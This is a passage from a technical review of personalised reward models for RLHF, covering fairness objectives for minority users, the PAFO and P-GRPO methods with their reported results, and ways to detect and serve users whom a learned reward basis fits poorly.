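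The majority's loss in the running example is harder to resolve, because the minority benefits from it. Whether ninety users should give up 20 points each so that ten can gain 30 each is a question of values, and a developer might reasonably answer it differently for a writing assistant than for a service people depend on. Ramesh and colleagues acknowledge that max-min may be too conservative and suggest an adjustable trade-off between the worst case and the average.

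The simplest trade-off minimises (1 − λ) times the average loss plus λ times the highest loss, but it may offer limited choice. In the running example with squared error, any λ below about 26% gives the basis that abandons the minority, and any higher λ gives the equal split. A developer who wanted something in between would do better with the product objective.

### Does it need known groups?

Ramesh and colleagues' method needs a group label for every pick. Country or age labels would miss a minority spread evenly across countries and ages, as they do in audits. MaxMin-RLHF learns its groups from the picks, but the developer has to choose how many. With two groups, a 5% minority would probably end up in a group with many other users, and that group's reward would mostly reflect those users' preferences.

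A shared basis already has weights for each user, so it can be trained to minimise the largest loss of any individual, without defining groups. But this objective is again sensitive to noise in a single user's data and to idiosyncratic tastes that are hard to fit. A useful compromise is to minimise the average loss of the worst-off fraction of users, say the worst 10%, a measure known in finance as conditional value at risk. Any group that makes up at least 10% of users has an average loss no higher than this figure, so the objective protects every such group without anyone having to identify it.

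In the running example with squared error, averaging over any fraction of the worst-off users below 30% gives the equal split, and any larger fraction gives the basis that leaves out the minority. Averaging also limits the influence of any single user. Suppose one user who likes only dialogues joins the hundred. There are now four unrelated tastes and only two functions, so under pure max-min everyone loses half their reward. If the developer instead minimises the average error over the worst-off 10%, the best basis leaves out the dialogue lover, and everyone else loses a third of their reward, as before.

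## Can minority users gain without loss to the majority?

In the running example, the max-min basis helps the minority at the majority's expense. Zhao and colleagues look for a way to help the minority that makes nobody worse off. Economists call such a change a Pareto improvement. A new model θ is a Pareto improvement on an old one if

U_θ(g) ≥ U_old(g) for every group g, and U_θ(g) > U_old(g) for at least one group

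U(g) is the utility of group g, for example the negative of its average Bradley–Terry loss. A model is Pareto efficient if no other model is a Pareto improvement on it.

### When a Pareto improvement exists

With two functions, the ordinary basis in the running example is already Pareto efficient, so helping the minority always makes someone else worse off. Adding a third function removes this conflict.

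Hu, Xian and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Scalarization in Multi-Task Learning*, prove a general version of this for linear models trained on k tasks. The tasks share q features but weight them differently, and the theorem assumes that no task's best prediction is a blend of the others'. All tasks can reach their lowest possible squared error together if q is at least k, but they compete for the features if q is smaller. In a reward basis, q is the rank and each user is a task. Users whose tastes are blends of other people's don't need functions of their own, so the rank has to match the number of independent tastes, not the number of users. *Understanding and Improving Information Transfer in Multi-Task Learning* (2020) similarly finds that tasks in some non-linear networks interfere destructively only if the part they share is too small.

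Khan (2026), in *Capacity and Redundancy Trade-offs in Multi-Task Learning*, expresses the same conflict in terms of information:

I(Z; Y₁) + … + I(Z; Y_T) ≤ C + TC

I(Z; Y_t) is the information that the shared representation Z provides about the answers to task t. C is the most information that Z can carry about the input, and TC measures how much the answers to different tasks overlap. If three unrelated tastes need one bit each and Z can carry only two bits, Z must lose information about at least one taste, however good the training is. If two of the tastes are identical, TC is one bit and two bits are enough for all three. A developer can't calculate the required rank from this formula, because a basis function's score is a real number with no fixed size in bits.

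Even at a fixed rank, a Pareto improvement exists if the developer has fitted the basis badly. Suppose fitting stopped with one function for brevity and another that fits only noise. Replacing the noise function with one for formality would help 45 users, and replacing it with one for worked examples would help ten. Both changes are Pareto improvements, and the Pareto criterion gives no reason to prefer one over the other.

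A poorly chosen fairness goal can also leave room for everyone to gain. *Minimax Group Fairness* (2020) compares two goals on COMPAS, a dataset about criminal defendants in the United States. Requiring equal error rates across groups gave each group an error of 38–39%. Minimising the highest group error instead gave errors between about 29.5% and 32.5%, so every group did better. *Minimax Pareto Fairness* (2020) avoids this problem by choosing, from among the Pareto-efficient models, the one with the lowest worst-group error. That model can still be worse for the majority than an ordinarily trained one, as the equal split is in the running example.

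A developer can look for a change that helps every group by first computing the gradient of each group's utility, which is the change in the model's parameters that raises that utility fastest. The developer then finds the non-negative weights, summing to one, that make the weighted average of these gradients as short as possible. A small step along this shortest average improves every group unless the average is zero, as it must be when the model is Pareto-efficient.

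Zhao and colleagues consider this check too computationally demanding for large language models, partly because it has to be repeated at every training step. It would take little computation for a LoRe basis with about 41,000 adjustable numbers. However, the check can miss an improvement. Suppose a spare third function is zero everywhere and all users have zero weight on it. Every gradient for that function is then zero, even though using it for worked examples would help ten users and harm nobody.

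### How PAFO works

PAFO (Pareto fairness optimisation) is the method that Zhao and colleagues propose. It builds on P-RLHF's learned user vectors and also gives the model some responses that the user liked earlier. Training has five steps:

1. Divide the training users into a majority group and one or more minority groups.
2. Train a model on everyone's picks with the Bradley–Terry loss. This model serves as the majority's specialist.
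3. Make a copy for each minority group and train it further on that group's picks alone. These copies are the minority specialists.
4. For every pair in the training data, compute the reward margin (the chosen response's reward minus the rejected one's) using the specialist for that user's group.
5. Start the final model from a minority specialist chosen at random, and train it on everyone's picks to match both the picks and the specialists' margins.

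Training one model to reproduce another's outputs is called distillation. The loss in the last step is

α · (Bradley–Terry loss) + (1 − α) · CE( σ(m_T), σ(m_S) )

where m_T is the specialist's margin, m_S is the final model's margin, and CE is the cross-entropy, which is lowest when the two probabilities are equal. Developers need group labels to choose the specialist during training, but the final model never takes them as input.

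Distillation changes which users have the most influence on training. Under the Bradley–Terry loss, each pick's pull on the model is proportional to 1 − σ(m_S). In the earlier example, with probabilities of 95% for majority picks and 50% for minority picks, the total pull was 4.5 for the majority and 5 for the minority. Under distillation, the pull is proportional to σ(m_T) − σ(m_S). If the specialists give probabilities of 95% and 85%, the totals become 0 and 3.5. The majority's picks have no pull as long as the final model predicts them as well as the majority's specialist does, but they start to pull again if those predictions get worse.

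*Fair Distillation* (2024) used a similar design for medical images, with a separate teacher for each patient group and one final model. Separate teachers matter because a model can learn its teacher's mistakes. *Teacher's pet* (2021) found that distillation can harm subgroups for which the teacher is confidently wrong. P-RLHF made such a mistake in the job-hunt example, where PAFO raised the predicted chance of the rhymed answer from 2% to 66%.

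### What the theorems prove

Zhao and colleagues' first theorem splits the distillation update into two parts. One is a weighted sum of the groups' utility gradients, in which group g's weight is the average over its pairs of

( σ(m_g) − σ(m_S) ) / ( 1 − σ(m_S) )

where m_g is the margin from that group's specialist. This is the share of the final model's possible improvement on a pair that the specialist has already achieved. If the specialist gives the user's pick a probability of 88% and the final model gives it 27%, the share is 0.84. The other part of the update is a covariance term, which arises because this share varies from pair to pair.

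The theorem's proof that group weights are never negative assumes that the specialist gives every recorded pick at least as high a probability as the final model does, but real specialists will sometimes be wrong where the final model is right. Non-negative weights also don't guarantee a Pareto improvement. Ordinary training follows a sum of the same gradients weighted by group size, and it can still harm a minority.

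The second theorem compares the update with the shortest average of the gradients, which points in a direction that improves every group. The cosine of the angle between the two is at least

(μ − ν) / (1 + ν)

where μ is the cosine without the covariance term and ν is the length of that term relative to the weighted sum. If μ is 0.5 and ν is 0.2, the cosine is at least 0.25, which allows an angle of up to 76 degrees. If ν is larger than μ, the theorem doesn't rule out an update that points away from the improving direction. Zhao and colleagues report no measurements of μ or ν. Even a positive cosine doesn't mean that every group gains.

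The PAFO paper argues that μ should stay well above zero because both directions give more weight to groups that are doing badly. This isn't always true. When two groups' gradients are at right angles, their shortest weighted average gives more weight to the group with the smaller gradient, which is often the group the model already fits well. The evidence for PAFO therefore has to come from experiments.

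### Does PAFO beat simpler remedies?

Zhao and colleagues compared PAFO with two simpler changes to training. Reweighting multiplies the loss on minority users' picks by 1.1, 1.2 or 1.3. Regularisation adds a penalty for differences between users' reward distributions, though they don't give its formula. Ouyang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Reward Fairness in RLHF*, define a related measure of how even the reward margins a_i are:

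(Σ a_i)² / Σ a_i²

For two pairs, the measure is 1.6 if the margins are 3 and 1, and reaches its maximum of 2 if both are 2. It is also 2 if both margins are −2, even though the model then gets both pairs wrong. The measure is therefore useful only when combined with a loss that rewards correct predictions, so Ouyang and colleagues add it to the usual loss or multiply the two.

The table shows the accuracies on the simulated users described earlier.

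| Training | PersonalLLM minority | PersonalLLM majority | DSP minority | DSP majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P-RLHF | 70.3% | 89.3% | 69.7% | 78.4% |
| Regularisation | 71.3% | 90.1% | 69.1% | 79.0% |
| Reweighting | 73.3% | 90.1% | 72.7% | 76.4% |
| PAFO | 75.0% | 91.1% | 74.5% | 78.7% |

On PersonalLLM, all three methods improved both groups compared with P-RLHF, so a Pareto improvement did not require distillation. On DSP, reweighting lowered the majority's score by 2 points, regularisation lowered the minority's by about half a point, and only PAFO improved both groups. PAFO raised the majority's score by just 0.3 points, to the same level as the single reward (78.8%).

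On the PersonalLLM minority's 300 test pairs, PAFO got only five more right than reweighting and fourteen more than P-RLHF. On the DSP minority's 1,500 test pairs, PAFO got 72 more right than P-RLHF, a difference too large to be explained by the choice of test pairs. But Zhao and colleagues don't report how much the results vary between training runs, so some of the differences may come from that variation.

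The test of reweighting was also narrow. A weight of 1.3 raises the minority's share of the total loss weight from 15% to less than 19%, while equal shares would require a weight of 5.7. Among the weights that improved fairness, Zhao and colleagues reported the one that was best for the majority. Larger weights might have helped the minority more, but how much they would have harmed the majority is unknown.

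Research on multi-task learning gives another reason for a stronger comparison. Kurin, De Palma and colleagues (2022), in *In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning*, found that adding up the tasks' losses, with standard regularisation, worked as well as or better than complex methods for balancing tasks. *Do Current Multi-Task Optimization Methods in Deep Learning Even Help?* (2022) found that well-chosen weights match such methods, and warns that earlier studies had not tuned their baselines enough. However, finding good weights takes a lot of computation, and *AutoScale* (2025) calls it a major open challenge.

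Hu and colleagues prove that when a linear model has fewer shared features than tasks, some Pareto-efficient solutions, especially balanced ones, can be out of reach for any choice of task weights. If there are enough features, any positive weights lead to the same best solution. Reweighting might therefore be enough for a reward model with four billion parameters but fail for a basis with only a few functions.

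### What each part of PAFO contributes

Zhao and colleagues also tested versions of the method with parts missing.

| Version | PersonalLLM minority | PersonalLLM majority | DSP minority | DSP majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model trained on everyone | 70.3% | 89.3% | 69.7% | 78.4% |
| Minority specialist alone | 86.7% | 74.5% | 82.7% | 49.4% |
| Distillation without group-specific teachers | 71.3% | 90.3% | 69.6% | 78.9% |
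| Further fine-tuning instead of distillation | 73.7% | 89.5% | 67.4% | 77.8% |
| PAFO | 75.0% | 91.1% | 74.5% | 78.7% |

The minority specialist raises accuracy for the minority by 16 points on PersonalLLM and 13 on DSP, but lowers it for the majority by 15 and 29 points. On DSP, it predicts the majority's picks no better than chance. If the model trained on everyone is the only teacher, distillation restores the majority's accuracy but removes nearly all of the minority's gain. PAFO's results therefore depend on the group-specific teachers.

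PAFO keeps only 29% of the specialist's gain for the minority on PersonalLLM and 37% on DSP. On PersonalLLM, a system that used the specialist for minority users and the ordinary model for everyone else would have scored 86.7% for the minority, 12 points better than PAFO, and 89.3% for the majority, 2 points worse. Zhao and colleagues reject separate models because they need more storage and computation, and because a user's group is usually unknown when the system is in use. The extra storage would be modest here, since fine-tuning adds only a small set of weights to a common language model. A developer could also estimate a user's group by checking which model better predicts that user's earlier choices. Samadi and colleagues avoid separate models because treating populations differently raises legal and ethical concerns. These concerns seem more serious for groups defined by sex or race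 than for groups defined by taste.

PAFO did better than P-RLHF for both groups whether Zhao and colleagues defined the minority as 10%, 15% or 20% of users. The weight α mattered more than the minority's size. As α increased from 0.1 to 0.8, majority accuracy hardly changed, while minority accuracy first rose and then fell.

### Would PAFO help a shared basis?

Nobody appears to have tested PAFO on a linear reward basis. It could not produce a Pareto improvement in the running example, where the basis has two functions. A specialist could learn to reward worked examples, but the final model would have to fit all three tastes with two functions. Matching the specialists' margins more closely for one kind of user would therefore mean matching them less closely for another. PAFO might help if the basis had a third function that the search had failed to use, because the final model would start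 from a specialist that already used it.

The experiments are also easier than real use in several ways:

- Among real annotators, a group with low support rates would include careless people, and a specialist would learn from their errors too.
- A developer would have to estimate real users' groups from sparse picks.
- The test users had all taken part in training, so their learned vectors could already reflect their group. Someone new has no such vector, and the model must rely on that person's history. Accuracy did improve with more examples from a user's history.
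- The reported accuracies are group averages, and the DSP figures pool three minority styles. Some minority users may have lost accuracy while others gained.

Idiosyncratic users are a harder problem for PAFO because they don't form a group. If a developer groups the 15% of users with the lowest support rates, the group will include some idiosyncratic users, but its specialist will learn a compromise between people who may have nothing in common. Khan proves that splitting tasks into clusters works better than sharing one representation only if it removes more interference than it loses in useful overlap. This would favour a separate model for a user who overlaps with nobody, but the theorem concerns the information available in principle, not how much data it takes to learn it. A specialist for one PersonalLLM user would have 20 training picks, far short of the 500 or more that a separate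 model needs.

### Adjusting rewards when training the language model

*Personalized Group Relative Policy Optimization for Heterogenous Preference Alignment* (Wang, Peters and colleagues, 2026) addresses a later stage, in which the developer uses rewards to train the language model itself. GRPO, a common method for this, has the model write several responses to a prompt. It then calculates each response's advantage by subtracting the group's average reward from that response's reward and dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

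A variant called P-GRPO instead uses the average and standard deviation of all past rewards for the user's preference group. Suppose a minority group's past rewards average 0.3 with a standard deviation of 0.2, and the model writes two responses with rewards of 0.5 and 0.6. GRPO gives them advantages of −1 and +1, so it discourages the first even though it is unusually good for this group. P-GRPO gives them +1 and +1.5, so it encourages both.

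Wang and colleagues argue that GRPO favours common preferences because it treats rewards from different users as interchangeable. But GRPO, by their formula, compares only responses written for the same user and prompt. This makes their explanation doubtful, but it doesn't affect their results.

The method was tested on MovieLens, a dataset of film viewing, where the model had to pick the film a user watched next. Users were grouped by their profiles.

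| Method | Accuracy | Gap between best and worst group |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 71.9% | 12.5 points |
| VPL | 75.3% | 23.2 points |
| P-GRPO | 75.7% | 11.3 points |

P-GRPO raised the average and slightly narrowed the gap, whereas VPL reached nearly the same average with twice the gap. These figures don't show whether every group gained. Two writing tasks, book reviews and music descriptions, give better evidence of a Pareto improvement, because a language model judge preferred P-GRPO's texts to GRPO's more often than not in every group.

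The method depends on grouping users well. The gain disappeared when Wang and colleagues assigned users to groups at random. The gap was smallest with about 20 groups. With very many groups, each had too few samples, so the method can't treat every user with unusual preferences as a separate group.

P-GRPO also can't correct a wrong reward, because rescaling a group's rewards doesn't change how its responses rank. If a shared basis gives the ten minority users zero weights, all their responses get a reward of zero, which is also their group's average. Every advantage is then zero, and the language model learns nothing about what these users want. This problem could not arise in the experiments, because their rewards came from known answers, such as the film the user watched next.

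## What can be done for a user whom the finished basis does not fit?

The remedies so far change how the developer trains the basis, but many users arrive only after training. If the basis fits one of them badly, the system can't help unless it detects that its predictions for that user are poor.

### Noticing a poor fit

A close match to the answers a user has already given is weak evidence that the basis suits them. With eight basis functions and unrestricted weights, some choice of weights will perfectly match 15 answers chosen by coin toss about 60% of the time. PReF fitted each volunteer's weights to 15 answers, so even a perfect fit would not have shown that the basis suited that volunteer.

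A better test is to predict each answer before adding it to the fit, then count the correct predictions. The table gives the calculated number of predictions a system needs to flag 80% of badly fitted users and only 5% of the others.

| Accuracy for well-fitted users | Accuracy for the badly fitted user | Predictions needed |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 50% | 8 |
| 67% | 33% | about 15 |
| 70% | 50% | about 40 |
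| 67% | 50% | about 50 |
| 67% | 60% | about 290 |

The first row resembles experiments with simulated users. An accuracy of 67% is more typical of real annotators, so the 10 to 20 answers PReF collects would rarely be enough. They might still reveal someone who wants the opposite of what the model predicts, as in the second row. Detecting a partial misfit, as in the last row, takes more answers than most people will give.

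Many flags will also be false. If the basis fits 20 of 1,000 users badly, the test flags 16 of those 20 and 49 of the other 980. Careless users add more false flags.

To tell an unusual preference from carelessness, the system can look for a pattern in its errors. For a feature that the basis lacks, such as worked examples, it can calculate

z = Σ (a_i − p_i)·h_i / √( Σ p_i(1 − p_i)·h_i² )

Here a_i is 1 if the user picked the first response in pair i and 0 otherwise, p_i is the predicted probability of that pick, and h_i is how much more of the feature the first response has than the second. If the errors are unrelated to the feature, z is usually between −2 and 2.

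A user who cares only about worked examples and always answers accordingly would stand out after about ten answers. If the system checks a hundred features and corrects for the number of checks, it needs about 25 answers. These numbers rise to about 45 and 105 if the user follows the preference in only 68% of answers. This method works only for features someone has thought to list, and only if the pairs differ on them.

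### The blind spot in PReF's questions

PReF always asks about the pair of responses whose reward difference is most uncertain. Shenfeld and colleagues measure this uncertainty, up to a common factor, by

√( dᵀH⁻¹d ), with H = Σ p_s(1 − p_s)·d_s d_sᵀ + β·I

The vector d contains the differences between the two responses' scores on the K basis functions. The sum runs over the questions already asked, p_s is the predicted probability for question s, β is the strength of the penalty on weights, and I is the identity matrix.

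The formula implies that PReF will never choose a pair of responses that differ only in a quality outside the basis, although Shenfeld and colleagues neither discuss nor test this. For such a pair, d is zero and so is the uncertainty, however badly PReF has predicted the user so far. The user's answers affect the formula only through the fitted probabilities p_s, so a series of wrong predictions does not in itself raise the uncertainty.

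The measure can be lowest for the user whom the basis fits worst. Suppose that β is 1 and the system has asked 60 questions, each with a score difference of 1 on a single function. If the fitted probabilities are 95%, the uncertainty for another such question is 1/√(60 × 0.95 × 0.05 + 1), or about 0.51. For a user with zero weights, all the probabilities are 50% and the uncertainty is 0.25. The system has correctly learned that this user doesn't care about the function, but it hasn't learned what the user does care about.

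Shenfeld and colleagues also guarantee that the user's true weights lie within a certain region with high probability. The guarantee assumes that true weights exist, which is false for a user outside the span.

Mixing in random questions would reduce the problem, because random pairs sometimes differ in qualities that the basis lacks. Fifteen selected questions were as useful as about forty random ones, so making a quarter of the questions random would lose roughly 16% of the information about the weights.

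### What each remedy can express

Once the system has found a badly fitted user, it needs some way to represent what that user wants.

| Remedy | What it can express | Answers needed from the user |
|---|---|---|
| More basis functions | Preferences present in the training data | A few more for each function |
| A direction of the user's own | Any preference that is linear in the embeddings | Tens for a listed feature, otherwise hundreds or more |
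| Shared low-rank adaptation | Changes to the network along shared directions | Thousands in the published test |
| A model per user | Anything the network can learn | More than 500 in PReF's tests |
| A written profile | Anything the user can describe and the language model can follow | None |

Adding functions does not help a newcomer with a unique taste, and it raises the estimation error. By the approximation used earlier for real annotators, ten extra functions add about 0.25 to the loss per pick for a user with 20 answers, unless a penalty restrains the weights. Lee and colleagues tried between 4 and 20 functions in their model. Average accuracy peaked at 8 functions on PersonalLLM and Reddit TLDR and at 12 on PRISM, then fell slightly.

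Another possibility is to keep the basis and add a direction that belongs to one user:

r_u(x, y) = w_u · φ(x, y) + v_u · e(x, y)

Here e(x, y) is the embedding from the frozen network, and v_u is the user's own direction. A penalty keeps v_u near zero until the user's answers support it. The model of Eldagla and colleagues has similar personal deviations, but they always stay inside the span of the shared basis.

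Learning an unrestricted direction takes many answers. If the embeddings vary equally in D independent directions and the user never makes a mistake, averaging the differences between chosen and rejected responses takes about 0.9·D answers to produce a direction that ranks 70% of pairs correctly. Real embeddings vary mostly along far fewer than 4,096 directions, but even 200 would require about 180 answers. If the system instead limits v_u to a list of named features, the few dozen answers that reveal the preference may be enough to start using it. No one appears to have tested either version on users whose preferences fall outside a fitted span.

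Low-rank adaptation changes the network itself. It adds the product of two thin matrices to a large matrix of frozen parameters. In the version by Liu and colleagues, user i has the parameters

Θ_i = Θ_init + B·W_i

where all users share B and each has their own W_i. If the large matrix has 4,096 rows and columns and the rank is 8, W_i contains 32,768 numbers, compared with eight weights in a linear basis of the same rank. It can therefore express much more, but it also takes more data to fit. In the bound of Liu and colleagues, the term for fitting one user grows in proportion to the number of columns of W_i, which is one for a linear basis. More answers still don't remove b_i, the approximation error in that bound.

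Liu and colleagues tested this on the five Reddit TLDR workers with the most labels, using 5,373 comparisons from each. With Llama-3 8B, the best version reached 74.7% accuracy, compared with 73.3% for the best earlier method. With GPT-J 6B, the figures were 66.9% and 66.1%. All five workers took part in training, so the test doesn't show whether a newcomer could use the shared matrix B. The workers probably also agreed on most pairs, as the five in Dong and colleagues' study did.

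In tests with simulated users whose preferences the basis could largely represent, a separate model needed about 25 times as much data as PReF to reach the same performance. For a user entirely outside the span, PReF would stay near 50% accuracy, so a separate model would be better as soon as it beat chance. Shenfeld and colleagues got the best results from separate models by training only the last layer when they had 5 to 40 answers, and the whole network when they had 100 or more.

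A written profile needs no comparisons and isn't limited to preferences the basis can express. Someone who wants every answer as a dialogue can ask for that. On average, though, profiles did worse than fitted weights in PReF's tests. Responses personalised with instructions that PRISM participants had written themselves beat unpersonalised ones 61.9% of the time, while PReF reached 76.7% after five answers and 80.2% after ten. A language model playing the participants made these judgements, and Shenfeld and colleagues had trained the basis on choices simulated in the same way, which may have favoured PReF. The averages also don't show which method works better for a person whose written request has no counterpart in the basis, the most relevant case here.

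A system can also use a person's past choices as input instead of fitting weights, as VPL does with a trained network. In simulations with the Attributes users, VPL's responses beat the original model's 78% of the time after five choices and 80% after both ten and twenty, while PReF's rate rose from 77% to 85%. VPL's network learns from the training users which differences matter, so it may overlook an unfamiliar taste. Putting the examples in a language model's prompt avoids that limit, but the model then has to work out the preference from a few texts that differ in many ways.

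### Weights as probability distributions

Variational reward factorisation (VRF), the method of Lee and colleagues, represents how uncertain a user's preferences are, as well as what they are. It works as follows:

1. A small network turns each of the user's earlier picks into a normal distribution in a 64-dimensional space of preferences.
2. VRF multiplies these distributions together to get one distribution for the user. If pick i has mean m_i and variance s_i² in some coordinate, the combined variance is 1/Σ(1/s_i²), and the combined mean is the average of the m_i weighted by 1/s_i².
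3. Each basis function has its own distribution in the same space. The user's weight on function k is proportional to exp(−D_k/τ), where D_k is the squared distance between the user's distribution and that of function k, and τ is a constant. The weights are positive and sum to one.
4. VRF divides the predicted reward difference between two responses by √(1 + πV/8), where V is the weighted variance of the score differences across the basis functions.

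The last step makes predictions less confident when the functions disagree. Suppose a user has equal weights on two functions, one that scores the first response 4 points above the second and one that scores it 2 points below. The average difference is 1, which would normally mean a 73% chance of picking the first response. V is 9, so VRF predicts 62% instead.

For new users in the most diverse PersonalLLM setting, VRF scored 95.1% and a single reward scored 90.5%. For new users on Reddit TLDR and PRISM, VRF scored about 62% and the single reward about 60%. VRF's predicted probabilities were also more reliable in most tests. On PRISM, the average gap between predicted probabilities and actual frequencies fell from 8.4 percentage points to 2.7, but on TLDR with 150 comparisons per user it rose slightly.

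The gain of about two points on real annotators may not come from personalisation, because VRF also differs from the single reward in its loss function and number of outputs. The experiments don't include a version of VRF that gives everyone the same weights.

### Does less influence for uncertain users help unusual ones?

Lee and colleagues prove that a pick's pull on the basis functions approaches zero as V grows. V tends to be large when a user's weights are spread over several conflicting functions. In the example above, the total pull on the two functions is about a third smaller than with the ordinary loss.

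Reducing the influence of users with spread-out weights can help minority users if the people with such weights are mostly careless, because their mistakes then affect the basis less. But a user with a preference that the basis hasn't learned may also have spread-out weights, since no function matches it well. Training then reduces the influence of the picks from which the basis could have learned that preference. VRF also has a term that pushes the functions' distributions apart, which could free a function for a rare preference. Removing this term lowered average accuracy on PersonalLLM by 3.6 points, but the average doesn't show which users lost accuracy.

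Lee and colleagues divided new users into three groups by VRF's own uncertainty and found that it beat the other methods in every group. This isn't a test on minority users, because the formulas allow VRF to be quite certain about someone it doesn't fit:

- The combined variance in step 2 doesn't depend on the means. Two picks with means of 3 and −3 give the same variance as two picks with means of 3 and 3, unless the network gives the conflicting picks wider distributions to begin with.
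- V is zero when all basis functions give the same score difference. If they all favour one response by 3, VRF predicts that every user has a 95% chance of picking it, including a user who wants the opposite.
- The weights in step 3 depend only on how the distances to the functions differ. Adding the same amount to every D_k leaves the weights unchanged, so a user far from all the functions can get the same weights as one close to them.

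A large distance to the nearest basis function might therefore indicate a poor fit, and VRF could check for this with almost no extra computation. No one appears to have tested this approach. It could fail because training pulls users' distributions towards those of the basis functions, so a person with a rare preference may appear close to one of them.

### The test on 60 new users

Eldagla and colleagues tested whether fitted weights help real newcomers. They fitted a basis and a population direction to 140 Community Alignment participants and froze both. Then they fitted personal deviations for 60 other participants, using 5 to 50 answers from each, and repeated the test with three random seeds.

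| Answers per new user | Population direction | With personal weights | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 66.6% | 65.4% | −1.2 ± 1.3 |
| 10 | 66.6% | 65.5% | −1.1 ± 1.0 |
| 25 | 66.6% | 66.3% | −0.3 ± 0.4 |
| 50 | 66.6% | 66.1% | −0.5 ± 0.3 |

The personal weights never did better than the population direction. With five answers they did 1.2 points worse, but that is about as large as the variation between seeds, so the evidence that they do harm is weaker than the evidence that they don't help. This agrees with the null result for known users. The pretrained reward model scored lower, at 63.8%, so newcomers did benefit from the basis, but only from the part that is the same for everyone.

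Lee and colleagues found similar results for earlier methods. For new PRISM users, their version of LoRe scored 59.7%, slightly below the 60.2% of a single reward. For new users in the most diverse PersonalLLM setting, LoRe scored 88.6% and PReF 81.1%, compared with 90.5% for the single reward. PReF had scored 94.4% for users who took part in training, so a method that works well for those users may not work well for new ones.

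As with the known users, a few newcomers may have gained without noticeably raising the average. The test changed only the weights inside the basis, so it can't show what a remedy would achieve for a user whose preferences lie outside the span.

### Default, more questions or admitted uncertainty

Given these results, the population direction is the sensible starting point for a new user. But it misranks most pairs for someone whose preferences are the opposite of most people's, so the system also needs a way to move away from it.

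One option is to switch to personal weights only after they have predicted the user's answers better than the default weights have. Suppose the default and personal rewards disagree on 20% of pairs, and the personal reward is right on 65% of those. Switching would raise accuracy by six percentage points, but confirming the advantage would take about 67 disagreements, or roughly 330 random questions. Asking only about pairs on which the rewards disagree would take about 67 questions. That is still a lot for a chatbot user, but the system could occasionally offer two responses during normal use and collect the choices gradually.

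If both rewards predict the user badly, more questions of the same kind won't help. The system should then vary qualities that the basis doesn't cover, or ask the user what is missing. An open question has a large advantage because the user can name a preference that no one had listed in a single sentence, but people can't always say why they prefer one response to another.

A system that admits uncertainty limits the damage in the meantime, but it still has to decide what to write. For this kind of situation, Liu and colleagues use a cautious algorithm that takes all reward functions close to the fitted one and chooses the behaviour with the largest worst-case advantage over a reference model. For a user outside the span, the set of plausible rewards would have to be much wider. If it included every possible reward, only copying the reference model would be guaranteed never to do worse than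 it, so an extremely cautious system would return to default behaviour.

The system can at least tell the user that it hasn't learned their preferences, and offer the default response alongside one that follows their written request. With the user's permission, the developer can save their choices between the two for training the next basis. If several people share the preference, a later basis may be able to represent it. For a preference that nobody else shares, the system will probably still have to rely on the user's written requests.
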